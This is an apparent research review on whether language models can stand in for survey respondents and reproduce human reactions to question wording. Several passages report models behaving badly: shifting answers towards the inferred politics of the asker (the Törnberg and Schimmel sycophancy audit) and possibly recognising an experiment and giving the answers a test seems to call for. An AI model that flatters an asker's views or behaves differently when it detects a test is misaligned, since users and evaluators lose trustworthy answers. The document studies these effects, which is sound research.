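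Assistants that do answer tend to choose socially approved options. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 invented respondents. Nine of the questions had an answer that the researchers classed as socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the models' answers leaned further towards that option than people's did by an average of 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini.

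Chapala and colleagues suspect that much of this comes from developers' efforts to suppress stereotypes. They can't confirm this from their experiment, because all three models had been through post-training and there was no base model for comparison. The socially desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so the models' answers may reflect a political lean to the left rather than social desirability bias.

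Either tendency could distort a wording effect. A model that strongly favours more help for the poor may choose "too little" whether the question uses "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", which would flatten the effect. If an emotional word makes the approved answer more obvious, the model may instead react too strongly.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias by changing the prompt. The most successful change was to ask what "this respondent" would think, instead of "what do you think", and to replace some evaluative words with neutral ones. This reduced the average distance from people's answers on the approval scale by 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for GPT-4.1 mini, but increased it by 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. Only the Llama 3.1 8B result was clear enough to suggest that the effect would extend to other questions. Changing only to the third person worked more reliably for both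 Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini.

Two of the other changes acted like preambles, adding text without changing the question. One promised that nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity, a standard technique for reducing people's reluctance to give unpopular answers. The other asked the model to put reasoning ahead of emotion. Both moved GPT-4.1 mini's answers further from people's, by 0.07 and 0.04 on the same scale, and neither consistently helped the Llama models. A reassurance that makes people more candid can therefore make a simulation less accurate, although Chapala and colleagues did not test these preambles on people.

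### Whether the findings hold for newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the "forbid" and "allow" test on 2026 models. The best-known results come from models more than three years old, and scrambled words may not affect current assistants the same way. The evidence on newer models is indirect and supports some of the older findings better than others.

Recent models still often give fixed answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. In 82.7% of the combinations of question and model, all 33 answers were the same, even though the researchers reversed the order of the options in 12 of the 33 runs. The study did not simulate a survey or give the models personas. But on political topics, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini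 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never changed sides when a question used the other side's terms.

Some models seem to have become less sensitive to the order of options. In the sycophancy study, putting an option first made models only 2 points more likely to choose it. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose answers to some yes/no questions shifted by as much as 23 points when the order changed. Researchers therefore have to check each model, even recent ones.

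Models also still tend to favour "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) followed up Tjuatja and colleagues' work with 37,975 question variations, and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no", including models that reason before answering. Those results come from legal texts and logic problems. If the same leanings appear in opinion surveys, a rerun of the 2023 test could produce a large human-like effect in one model and a large reversal in another, even if the word "forbid" had no effect on either.

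A better test would change only the verb and reverse the order of "yes" and "no" in half the runs. Some questions would also need to offer a choice between two full statements, because reversing the order cancels out a preference for the first option but not one for the word "yes". Versions with typos would show how much the answers shift when the meaning stays the same. The same questions would have to go to people in a split ballot.

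## Whether models respond to emotion or to meaning and political signals

Even if a careful split ballot found that a loaded word shifted a model's answers exactly as much as people's, the result wouldn't explain why. The word "welfare" annoys many Americans and brings particular programmes to mind, and conservatives tend to use it more critically than liberals do. Any of these could affect a model's answer.

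The cause of a model's reaction matters to anyone using the model to test a wording that people haven't answered yet. A model that reacts mainly to political associations could correctly predict how people respond to "welfare" but not how they respond to a frightening word that neither party favours.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause of changed answers is a word's emotional charge. Models learn from text by people who write differently when angry or afraid, so an intense word may make a strong answer more likely even if the question's meaning stays the same.

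A loaded word may also change a question's meaning. Rasinski suggested that "law enforcement" may include parking tickets, while "halting the rising crime rate" doesn't. A model that represents both phrases accurately should answer the two questions differently, even if it doesn't react to emotion.

Word choice can also be a clue to the asker's politics. Someone who asks about "illegal immigrants" is more likely to be conservative than someone who asks about "undocumented migrants". Chat assistants tend to agree with their users, so a model may lean towards the answer such a person would prefer.

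Each cause predicts something different for a new pair of words. The examples below are invented.

| Cause | Pair that should shift answers | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional charge | Should the city have dangerous dogs "put to sleep" or "killed"? | An upsetting sentence about something else should also shift answers |
| Change in meaning | Should the city spend more on "bus services" or on "reducing traffic"? | The gap should shrink if both versions list exactly what the money would buy |
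| Political clue | Do you trust the "Democratic Party" or the "Democrat Party" (a form used mostly by Republicans)? | The gap should shrink if both versions state who is asking |

Real pairs of terms often differ in emotion, meaning and political signals all at once. For example, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their contested terms are not always equivalent in meaning, so any of the three differences could explain the shifts they found.

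### Clues to the asker's politics

The best evidence on political signals comes from Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. They left the questions unchanged but sometimes added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

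Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. With it, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. A sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised it to between 85% and 93%, and one from a university researcher changed it by no more than 5 points. The models were therefore reacting to the asker's politics and not just to an extra sentence.

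The conservative sentence had a much larger effect than the progressive one, partly because the models' answers already leaned left and had less room to move in that direction. The models also seemed to treat the asker as left-leaning by default. On 30 of the questions, Törnberg and Schimmel had them predict which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models chose the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time.

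This suggests a test for loaded words. If political clues cause the shift, replacing a neutral term with a conservative one should usually change a model's answers more than replacing it with a liberal one. Emotional charge alone doesn't predict that difference.

However, a single word is a much weaker clue to the asker's politics than a sentence announcing the asker's party. The experiment also did not test personas, since the models answered as themselves. A persona prompt such as "You are a strong Democrat" gives the model another basis for choosing an answer, which could reduce the influence of the asker's politics.

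### Sadness, anger and public assistance

Another approach is to change the respondent's emotion and keep the question the same. Small and Lerner (2008), in *Emotional Policy*, did this with people in two studies of a welfare case. They studied incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the decision, such as an event in the person's life. Compared with people in a neutral state, angry people recommended less assistance and sad people recommended more. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a general bad mood can't explain the results. The difference between sad and angry people disappeared when the researchers limited participants' capacity to think about the case.

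Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for models in *Sparks of Rationality*. They tested small and mid-sized open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, some of which reason in writing before they answer. The welfare task used short, neutrally worded cases. In one, a patient recovering from pneumonia needs home oxygen, and the deposit and first refill cost $225. The model rated how public assistance for the case should change on a five-point scale from "Significantly Increased" to "Significantly Decreased".

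The researchers induced emotions in two ways. They prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion, with examples of what someone in that state might say. They also used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it writes. They derived those numbers from the difference between emotional and neutral text.

In many of the models, sadness raised the recommended assistance, as it does in people. Anger often raised it too, although anger lowers it in people. In Qwen3-4B, the model Tak and colleagues studied most closely, prompting with either emotion had no reliable effect, but steering with either one significantly increased assistance. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

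Tak and colleagues suggest that the anger they induced may include moral outrage, which could make a model more generous to someone in need. The steered model recommended harsher punishment in legal cases, as angry people do, so the induced anger had at least one expected effect. The choice of cases might also matter, because a pneumonia patient who needs oxygen has done nothing wrong and gives little reason for anger.

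If the word "welfare" lowers support among people partly by making them angry, a model in which anger increases support for assistance can't reproduce the effect in the same way. If the model's answers still become less generous when the question uses "welfare", the word's meaning or political associations are a more likely cause.

The two methods also gave different results on other tasks. Sadness raises the price people will pay for an object and lowers the price at which they will sell one. Qwen3-4B's average buying price was $7.89 in the neutral condition, and its selling price was $5.17. Steering towards sadness reproduced the human effect on buying, raising the price to $9.95, but barely changed the selling price ($5.21). The sadness prompt reproduced the effect on selling, lowering the price to $4.45, but it also lowered the buying price to $7.44.

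One reason may be that a prompt leads the model to reason about how an emotional person ought to behave. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to pretend to be angry and choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an angry person might not care, and answered that it was indifferent. When it was steered towards anger instead, it took the $30. A persona prompt that describes a respondent as angry could likewise make the answer depend on the model's idea of angry people.

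Another task came closer to testing emotional wording. The models rated policy proposals, such as a 1% rise in a city's sales tax, that were justified by either sad reasons (poor pensioners may lack heating) or infuriating ones (more people may make fraudulent claims). Earlier research found that sad people were more persuaded by sad reasons and angry people by infuriating ones, mainly among people who like to think things through. Qwen3 showed little sign of this pattern. Its support was higher in a sad state than in an angry one, which was one of the most consistent results across the model families. But the two sets of reasons also made different claims, so the task doesn't isolate the effect of emotional language.

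Emotion may affect models too strongly in some settings. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that emotion affected models' decisions about punishing unfairness more than it affected people's, while the cost of punishing affected them less. But these experiments, like those of Tak and colleagues, study emotions that affect a decision. They don't show that one emotional word in a survey question can produce such an effect.

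### Emotional sentences before an unchanged question

An emotional preamble tests the effect of emotional language more directly because it doesn't change the question's meaning. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added short sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise to questions from six standard tests. The tests covered maths, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and mixed difficult reasoning tasks. One angry sentence was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

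In most cases, the sentences barely changed how many questions the models answered correctly. The table shows the results for the four models tested on school maths problems. Each range gives the changes across the six emotions, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without emotion | Change with emotional sentence first | Change with emotional paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | −0.4 to +0.5 | −6.6 to −1.5 |
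| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | −1.8 to +0.2 | −7.7 to −2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | −0.4 to +0.1 | −7.8 to −1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | −0.2 to +0.2 | −7.3 to −1.3 |

Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" had little extra effect, and sentences written by graduate students gave about the same results as ones by GPT-4o. The effects varied more on questions about social situations, where feelings may be relevant to the answer, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

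Rewording alone could have caused the drop in the last column, since a paraphrase can make a maths problem harder to follow or accidentally change a detail. Zhao and colleagues had no neutral paraphrases for comparison, so the drop doesn't establish that emotion matters more when it is part of the question.

These results are only weak evidence that preambles don't affect opinions. The models solved nearly all the maths problems, so their accuracy had little room to change. A change in odds that raises agreement from 50% to 62% would move an accuracy of 95% only to about 97% or 92%, depending on its direction. A preamble could therefore have a small effect on maths accuracy and a large one on opinions.

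Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotional sentence for each question, and its choices usually improved accuracy more than using the same emotion for every question. The preambles therefore seem to help on some questions and hurt on others. In an opinion survey, they might raise support for one policy and lower it for another.

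A preamble such as "I'm terrified" describes the asker's feelings, whereas an emotion term in the question, as in "How terrified are you of crime?", asks about the respondent's. Emotion terms also describe feelings of different strengths, so changing the term changes what the question means. If emotion terms shift answers and equally intense preambles don't, the change in meaning is the more likely explanation. Rupprecht and colleagues' plea can't settle this, because it was aimed at refusals.

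Some experiments on tone don't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of meaning. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, put 52 questions to GPT-4 in positive, neutral and negative versions. The positive version of a question about justice began "Isn't it obvious", and the negative version called the same claim "dubious". These are leading questions, so GPT-4 may have been agreeing with the asker. On sensitive topics, 67% of answers to negative versions were negative, compared with 8% of answers to neutral ones, which contradicts Bardol's conclusion that tone effects vanish on those topics.

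### Whether answers follow word similarity

Some of the same shifts could have a simpler cause, which is that a model chooses whichever answer most resembles the other text in its prompt. If a persona has already agreed that "the government wastes money", a question about "welfare" might resemble that statement more than a question about "the poor" does. The answers would then differ even though the model wasn't reacting to emotion or to the asker.

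Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, compared language models with a program that uses only text similarity. They took real people's responses to two surveys, one about automated cars and one about light electric vehicles, and hid some of the answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small then predicted the hidden answers from the rest.

The similarity program did the same task in a mechanical way. It combined each question with each possible answer and turned the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then chose the answer closest to something the person had already said. For a new question q and possible answers a, it chose

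$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; \max_j \; \cos\big(e(q,a),\, e(q_j,a_j)\big)$$

where e is the embedding, cos measures similarity, and the pairs with subscript j are the person's known answers.

On the survey about automated cars, all three models predicted people's answers better than the program did. On the other survey, their advantage was smaller, and with 20% of answers known, or about four per person, none of the models was clearly better than the program. The best version of the program reproduced the relationships between answers more closely than the models did, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the models.

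The data from the survey about automated cars are public, so the models may have learned from them in training, but the other survey's data are not public. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may rely on general similarity when they know little about the topic or the person. But similar scores don't prove that the models used a similar method, and this survey didn't test changes in wording.

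There is also evidence that models can outperform simple statistical methods. When Bafna and colleagues ranked their new Baltimore questions by average answer, GPT-4.1's ranking correlated with people's at 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two baselines built from the previous year's answers.

If simulated answers follow word similarity, a neutral paraphrase that changes the text as much as an emotional word does could shift them as much. The model could also fail to respond to a small wording change that matters to people. "Forbid" and "allow" appear in many of the same sentences, so a similarity method may treat them as similar even though they have opposite meanings.

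People's answers partly follow word similarity too, so a model that follows it isn't always wrong. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl cite research by Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues, who used the similarity between questions to explain 60% to 86% of the variance in people's answers to a leadership questionnaire. A model that depends on similarity could therefore match people on ordinary questions and still react wrongly when a pollster changes one word.

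Looking inside a model doesn't easily show whether it responds to emotion or to meaning and political signals. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested six small models on 96 short clinical scenes that convey emotion without naming it. Patterns in the models' internal numbers perfectly separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones, which suggests that the models represent more than emotion words.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses stories from another study to show that banning emotion words from a story doesn't rule out word association. A story about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often appear near "desperate". A simple method based on averaged word vectors, with no language model, identified the right emotion out of twelve 28% to 33% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance.

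### A design that would separate the causes

No published study appears to have changed only an emotion term and compared the effect on matched samples of people and simulated respondents, though one could exist in a psychology or survey-methods journal. Chapala and colleagues came fairly close by giving their personas more neutral versions of survey questions. But they also changed the answer options for several questions, and they compared the personas' answers with people's answers to the original wording.

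A better experiment would use three kinds of question pairs:

- Emotional pairs, which have the same meaning but differ in intensity, such as "put to sleep" and "killed" for a dangerous dog.
- Political pairs, which name the same thing in words that different parties use but are about equally emotional.
- Neutral paraphrases, which change the words but not the meaning, emotion or political association.

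Researchers would first ask a separate group of people to rate every pair on all three qualities. They would drop an emotional pair if raters thought one version asked for something different or sounded more Republican. The neutral paraphrases should change the text about as much as the other pairs do, as measured by embeddings. If the paraphrases shifted a model's answers as much as the other pairs did, there would be little reason to attribute the other shifts to emotion or politics.

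The same questions would go to people in a split ballot and to personas based on those people, with the order of the answer options reversed in half the personas' runs. Repeating the political pairs with and without a statement of who is asking would test whether the model reacts to the asker. Repeating them with and without the persona's party would test whether the model infers the respondent's politics from the word.

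The experiment would need many word pairs, because any one pair may have an unusual effect. If there are K pairs of a given kind, and n people answer each version, the standard error of their average effect is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

where σ is how much the true effect varies between pairs and p is the share who agree. Suppose that σ is 5 percentage points and opinion is evenly divided. If 1,000 people answered 40 emotional pairs, about 500 would see each version, and the 95% margin of error would be about 1.8 points. That is precise enough to detect an average effect of 5 points, about what "caring for the poor" added in Rasinski's study. Using ten times as many people would reduce the margin only to 1.6 points, while doubling the number of pairs would reduce it to 1.3.

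Researchers would need to report the effects separately for each kind of pair. Suppose people's answers shifted by 6 points on emotional pairs and 2 on political pairs, while the model's shifted by 2 points on emotional pairs and 6 on political pairs. With equal numbers of each kind, both averages would be 4 points and the effect ratio would be 1, even though the model had reacted too little to emotion and too much to politics.

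## Whether accuracy on known surveys carries over to new wordings

A pollster with a new question has no human answers to check a simulation against, so they can only judge the simulation by its record on other questions. Defenders of simulated respondents point to good matches with past polls and experiments. Critics reply that a good record doesn't show that a simulation will be accurate on a new wording. A model can give realistic answers that still don't shift with wording the way people's answers do, and it may have matched a famous experiment because its training data described the experiment.

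Accuracy can fail to carry over even between neighbouring questions in one survey. In Kim and Cho's simulated Korean panel, 100% of the personas run on Gemini and 92.4% of those run on EXAONE, a Korean model, used YouTube, close to the 95.5% of real respondents. But only 27.1% of the Gemini personas and 32.4% of the EXAONE personas watched short-form video, compared with 86.5% of real respondents.

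### Realistic answers and accurate effects

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Zonghan Li and Feng Ji tested the critics' point using an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of eleven messages or exercises, or none. One message told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another described the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and could do a task to have up to eight trees planted.

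Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answer as each participant, based on age, sex, country, education, political views and a few other facts. If the participant had received a message, the prompt included its text. Li and Ji put all three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated two errors from the same simulated answers:

$$E_{\text{answers}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad E_{\text{effect}} = \big|(\hat{y}_T - \hat{y}_C) - (y_T - y_C)\big|$$

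In the first formula, y with subscript i is one person's real answer, and the hat marks the simulated one. In the second, T marks the average answer of people who received a message, and C marks the average for people who didn't. The answer error measures realism. The effect error is the absolute value of D, the difference between the model and human effects for one message in one country.

The language models' average answer error was 24.3 to 26.1 points. Two ordinary regression models that used the same background facts did about as well, at 23.0 and 23.7. But the language models' effect error was 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

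Li and Ji describe the regressions in two ways, and the meaning of that second comparison depends on which they used. Their methods section describes a separate regression for each message. Each would have been fitted to data from people who received that message, an advantage the language models didn't have. A note in the supplement describes regressions fitted to all participants together. Those would predict almost no effect for any message, which would mean that the language models did worse than a forecast of no effect.

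Across countries, the error in the answers was almost unrelated to the error in the effects. Their rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 would mean that the countries fell in the same order on both. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Chance alone would produce one or two such countries.

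Noise in the human data probably hides part of the relationship. Each message went to an average of only about 80 people per country. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured effect would differ from the true one by about 2.5 points on average because of sampling error. That is too small to explain the models' errors in estimating effects, but large enough to make a ranking of countries less reliable.

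Li and Ji then chose a prompt as a pollster would have to, without knowing the real effects. They tried five changes to the prompt on 5,093 people who had received no message. Of these changes, showing the model the answers of six similar people from the same country made its answers most realistic.

In the full experiment, this prompt gave all three models their lowest answer error, but it increased the effect error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's effect error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though, for each respondent who had received a message, the six examples came from people who had received the same message.

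A different prompt had the model infer the person's values, climate beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This prompt reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations and brought the overall figure down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. But it didn't consistently make the answers more realistic, so a researcher who checked only realism would have had little reason to prefer it.

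Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two more climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total. The table gives both errors in points.

| Prompt | 12 countries: answers | 12 countries: effects | 27 countries: answers | 27 countries: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Profile and six similar people's answers | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Values inferred first | 29.7 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

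In the 12-country experiment, adding similar people's answers to the prompt reduced both errors, so choosing the prompt with more realistic answers doesn't always make the effects less accurate. But in both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers had the most accurate effects.

### Why the two errors differ

Some of this is arithmetic. People's answers vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the message, so an error in the effect adds little to the total. Suppose a model's errors for individuals have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model also overstates a message's effect by 5 points. The typical error for people who received the message is then

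$$\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 20.6$$

An error of 5 points could be larger than the effect, but it makes the answers only 3% less accurate. Inaccurate answers can still give an accurate estimate of the effect, because an error that is the same with and without the message cancels out.

Li and Ji also suggest that GPT-4o-mini partly derives a persona's behaviour from its attitudes, so an effect on attitudes carries over to behaviour. Among people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with tree planting (0.11), while among the model's personas the correlation was 0.39. However, when the model was prompted to infer values first, its effects were the most accurate even though the correlation rose to 0.75, which is evidence against this being the main cause.

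Victoria Lin and colleagues give a third reason in *The Illusion of Intervention*, which is that changing the text can change whom the model simulates. They recommend asking personas about things the text couldn't have changed, such as their race. If those answers differ between versions, the two groups of personas aren't comparable.

Li and Ji tested small, older models on a single topic, and most of the messages were much longer than a survey question. Larger models might do better, but the arithmetic applies to any model, and the problem is worse for wording effects because they are often only a few points.

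Realism also depends on how researchers measure it. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two vaccine questions in the 2022 General Social Survey. On the question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts written like a survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual answers, compared with casual prompts. They also moved the overall distribution of its answers further from the real one, which didn't happen with the other two models. A claim that a model matches past polls could refer to either measure, and neither measures how the model responds when the question changes.

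### Models that react to wording when people don't

In their study of nine models from 2023, Tjuatja and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers to the original Pew questions matched the distribution of real Americans' answers, then compared these scores with the models' reactions to changes in wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had almost the same score but reacted very differently to the changes. For example, switching between "forbid" and "allow" had a large effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, in the same direction as people's, but no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's.

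The two qualities weren't entirely unrelated. Llama 2 70B had the highest score for matching opinions and, in Tjuatja and colleagues' judgement, the most human-like reactions across their five tests. Even so, its "forbid" and "allow" answers shifted strongly in the wrong direction, so a pollster who chose it for its realism would have got that wording effect wrong. (As with the other base models, a preference for the first option may explain the reversal.)

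A more recent study, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, includes human answers to both wordings. Sebastian Pohl and colleagues surveyed 391 people in the United Kingdom about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, a random half rated a favourable statement, such as "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income", and the rest rated its opposite. Participants then read three Reddit comments and rated the statement again. Six models simulated each participant's second rating, using their profile, their first rating and the comments they had read.

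The wording of the statement had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds on any of the topics. It did affect three of the models: Gemini 3 Flash (on basic income and weight-loss drugs), Claude Opus 4.6 (on basic income) and Llama 3.3 70B (on weight-loss drugs). On a five-point scale, Gemini's personas lowered their support for basic income by 0.54 points after seeing the favourable statement and by 0.05 after seeing the opposing one. People lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively.

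Sampling error is unlikely to explain why Gemini's gap (0.49) was larger than the human gap (0.07). About 195 people saw each version, so if individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the human gap would have a margin of error of about 0.2.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 also had the lowest errors of the six models in predicting individual participants' second ratings, and neither showed a significant bias on average. They were the best simulators in the study by the usual checks, but they still reacted to a wording that had no detectable effect on people's changes of mind.

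The wording did affect people's first ratings on penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, where those who saw the favourable statement were more supportive. The models received those ratings in the prompt, so the study can't show whether they would have reproduced this effect. When the models had to simulate the first ratings too, all six got the distribution wrong, and their second ratings also became inaccurate. A pollster testing a new question would likewise have no earlier answers to give the model. The study also swapped a statement for its opposite, which is a bigger change than adding an emotional word.

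### Recalling a result and recognising an experiment

If a model may have seen a survey's results in training, its accuracy on that survey is weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of new wordings. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score the answers and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

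Pohl and colleagues point out that this kind of knowledge should make a model's answers more like people's. It could therefore explain why a model matches people, but it can't easily explain why a model fails to. They cite Yuan Gao and colleagues, who found that models behaved more like people in well-known economic games than in less familiar ones.

A model might also recognise the type of experiment and produce the expected behaviour without remembering any figures. Joy Bose tried to separate these possibilities in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*. One of the experiments used the classic choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. People take the sure outcome more often when the options describe gains than when they describe losses. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B the textbook version, about a disease outbreak, and an invented version about a logistics failure. Some prompts named the experiment,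 and others presented it as a routine task.

The table shows how much more often the model took the sure outcome under the gain description, as a proportion. In people the difference is about 0.50.

| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented version | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The effect was larger for the invented version than for the textbook version. If the model had been repeating the published result, the opposite should have happened, because the invented version has no published result. The model may have learned a general pattern, in which people avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses, and applied it more freely to a story with no remembered answer.

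Bose can't rule out that the model instead recognized a test and gave the answers the test seemed to call for. Both explanations predict a larger effect when the prompt names the experiment. Prompts that misname the experiment, for example by describing the gain and loss task as a study of conformity, would help to separate the two. The comparison between scenarios also rests on one model and one pair of stories, so something particular to the logistics story could explain the larger effect. The near-zero effects when the prompt didn't name the experiment may only reflect how rarely the model gambled.

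Some models seem to depend on the textbook version of an experiment. Bose also adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group gives an obviously wrong answer and about a third of people go along with it. When the prompt named the experiment and gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the original line-judging task but only 4% of the time on an invented task. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 97% and 86%. Llama models made more mistakes on the invented task even when there was no group to follow, so that task was harder for them.

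A persona can change how a model responds to an experiment it recognises. When Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a persona that was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the gain and loss effect reversed, to −0.32 for the textbook version and −0.46 for the invented one. Simulated respondents always have a persona, so recognising an experiment wouldn't necessarily push their answers towards the published result.

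### What a correct "welfare" effect would prove

The same problem affects the best-known wording experiment, which compares "welfare" with "assistance to the poor". Simulated respondents could reproduce its 44-point gap because the model responds to the words as people do. But the model's training data may also have included the result, which is in many textbooks, or articles about polling that describe "welfare" as the unpopular label. Giving each persona only one version doesn't prevent this, because the General Social Survey's percentages for both wordings have been public for decades and a model could reproduce each from its training data.

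Researchers can test whether a model recalls a published result by asking for it. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) used this test while studying whether AI agents can reproduce published findings from the original data. An agent received a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and had to report the expected effect size. An answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure counted as possible memorisation.

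On a yes/no question with evenly divided opinion, 0.05 standard deviations is 2.5 percentage points. A model is unlikely to predict the welfare gap that closely by chance. But the test is useless for small effects, because a model that always predicted "no difference" would appear to have memorized the result for "space exploration", where the gap is 0.1 points.

A model that can't recall the figure might still have learned a general pattern, so researchers should also test similar wordings with different results, such as the other pairs in the General Social Survey. A model that has learned only that people prefer "assistance" to an unpopular label would predict that "assistance to other countries" is much more popular than "foreign aid", when the two are about equally popular. It might also fail to predict that "assistance to big cities" gets far less support than "solving the problems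 of the big cities".

These results are public too, though fewer texts discuss them. A cleaner test would describe an invented benefit programme under two new names, one warm and one harsh, and ask both people and the model about each version.

### A test that would settle the dispute

The best evidence that models can predict results they haven't read comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). It adds to the *Nature* study's finding that GPT-4 did well on experiments that weren't public when its training data ended. Vivalt collected the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, mostly randomised trials in economics. Models forecast the size of each effect from these plans, without web access. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended, using 1,459 questions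 from 36 papers.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its average squared error was 0.021. On the same questions, the average squared error was 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1, 0.035 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers, and 0.040 for a forecast of no effect. Astra's forecasts were also close to the right size on average. When its forecast was 0.10 standard deviations higher, the reported effect was about 0.09 higher. Astra therefore exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4 did in the *Nature* study.

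This strongly supports the defenders' claim that models can do more than repeat known results, but it doesn't yet show that simulated respondents react correctly to new wordings. Vivalt asked models to forecast each effect directly, not to answer as one persona after another, and the trials tested economic interventions. The models also worked from detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. A pair of survey questions provides far less information. On a yes/no question with evenly divided opinion, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points, which is large compared with the median gap of 4 points in the General Social Survey.

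A similar test for survey wording would need new pairs of questions with no published results, including some where researchers expect the wording to make no difference. Before anyone saw the human answers, the researchers would register the model's predictions, the persona prompt, the settings and the method for reading the model's answers. Polling organisations that already run split ballots could run such tests cheaply by collecting predictions before they publish their results.

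The scoring has to allow for error in the human results. With 500 people per version and evenly divided opinion, the standard error of a wording effect is about 3 points, so even a perfect prediction would typically miss the measured effect by that much. Vivalt corrects for this by subtracting the squared standard error from each squared forecast error:

$$E_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_q a_q\big((F_q - W_q)^2 - s_q^2\big)$$

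Here F is the forecast for question q, W is the measured effect, s is the standard error of W, and a is the weight on the question. Researchers could compare a model's score on wording effects with the scores of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no effect, and the other predicts the average effect of earlier wordings of the same kind.

The same model should also make each prediction both by answering as a sample of personas and by forecasting the gap directly. If the direct forecasts were accurate and the personas' answers weren't, the model would contain information about how people react to wording but fail to reproduce those reactions through personas. Pollsters could then use the direct forecasts instead of the personas.

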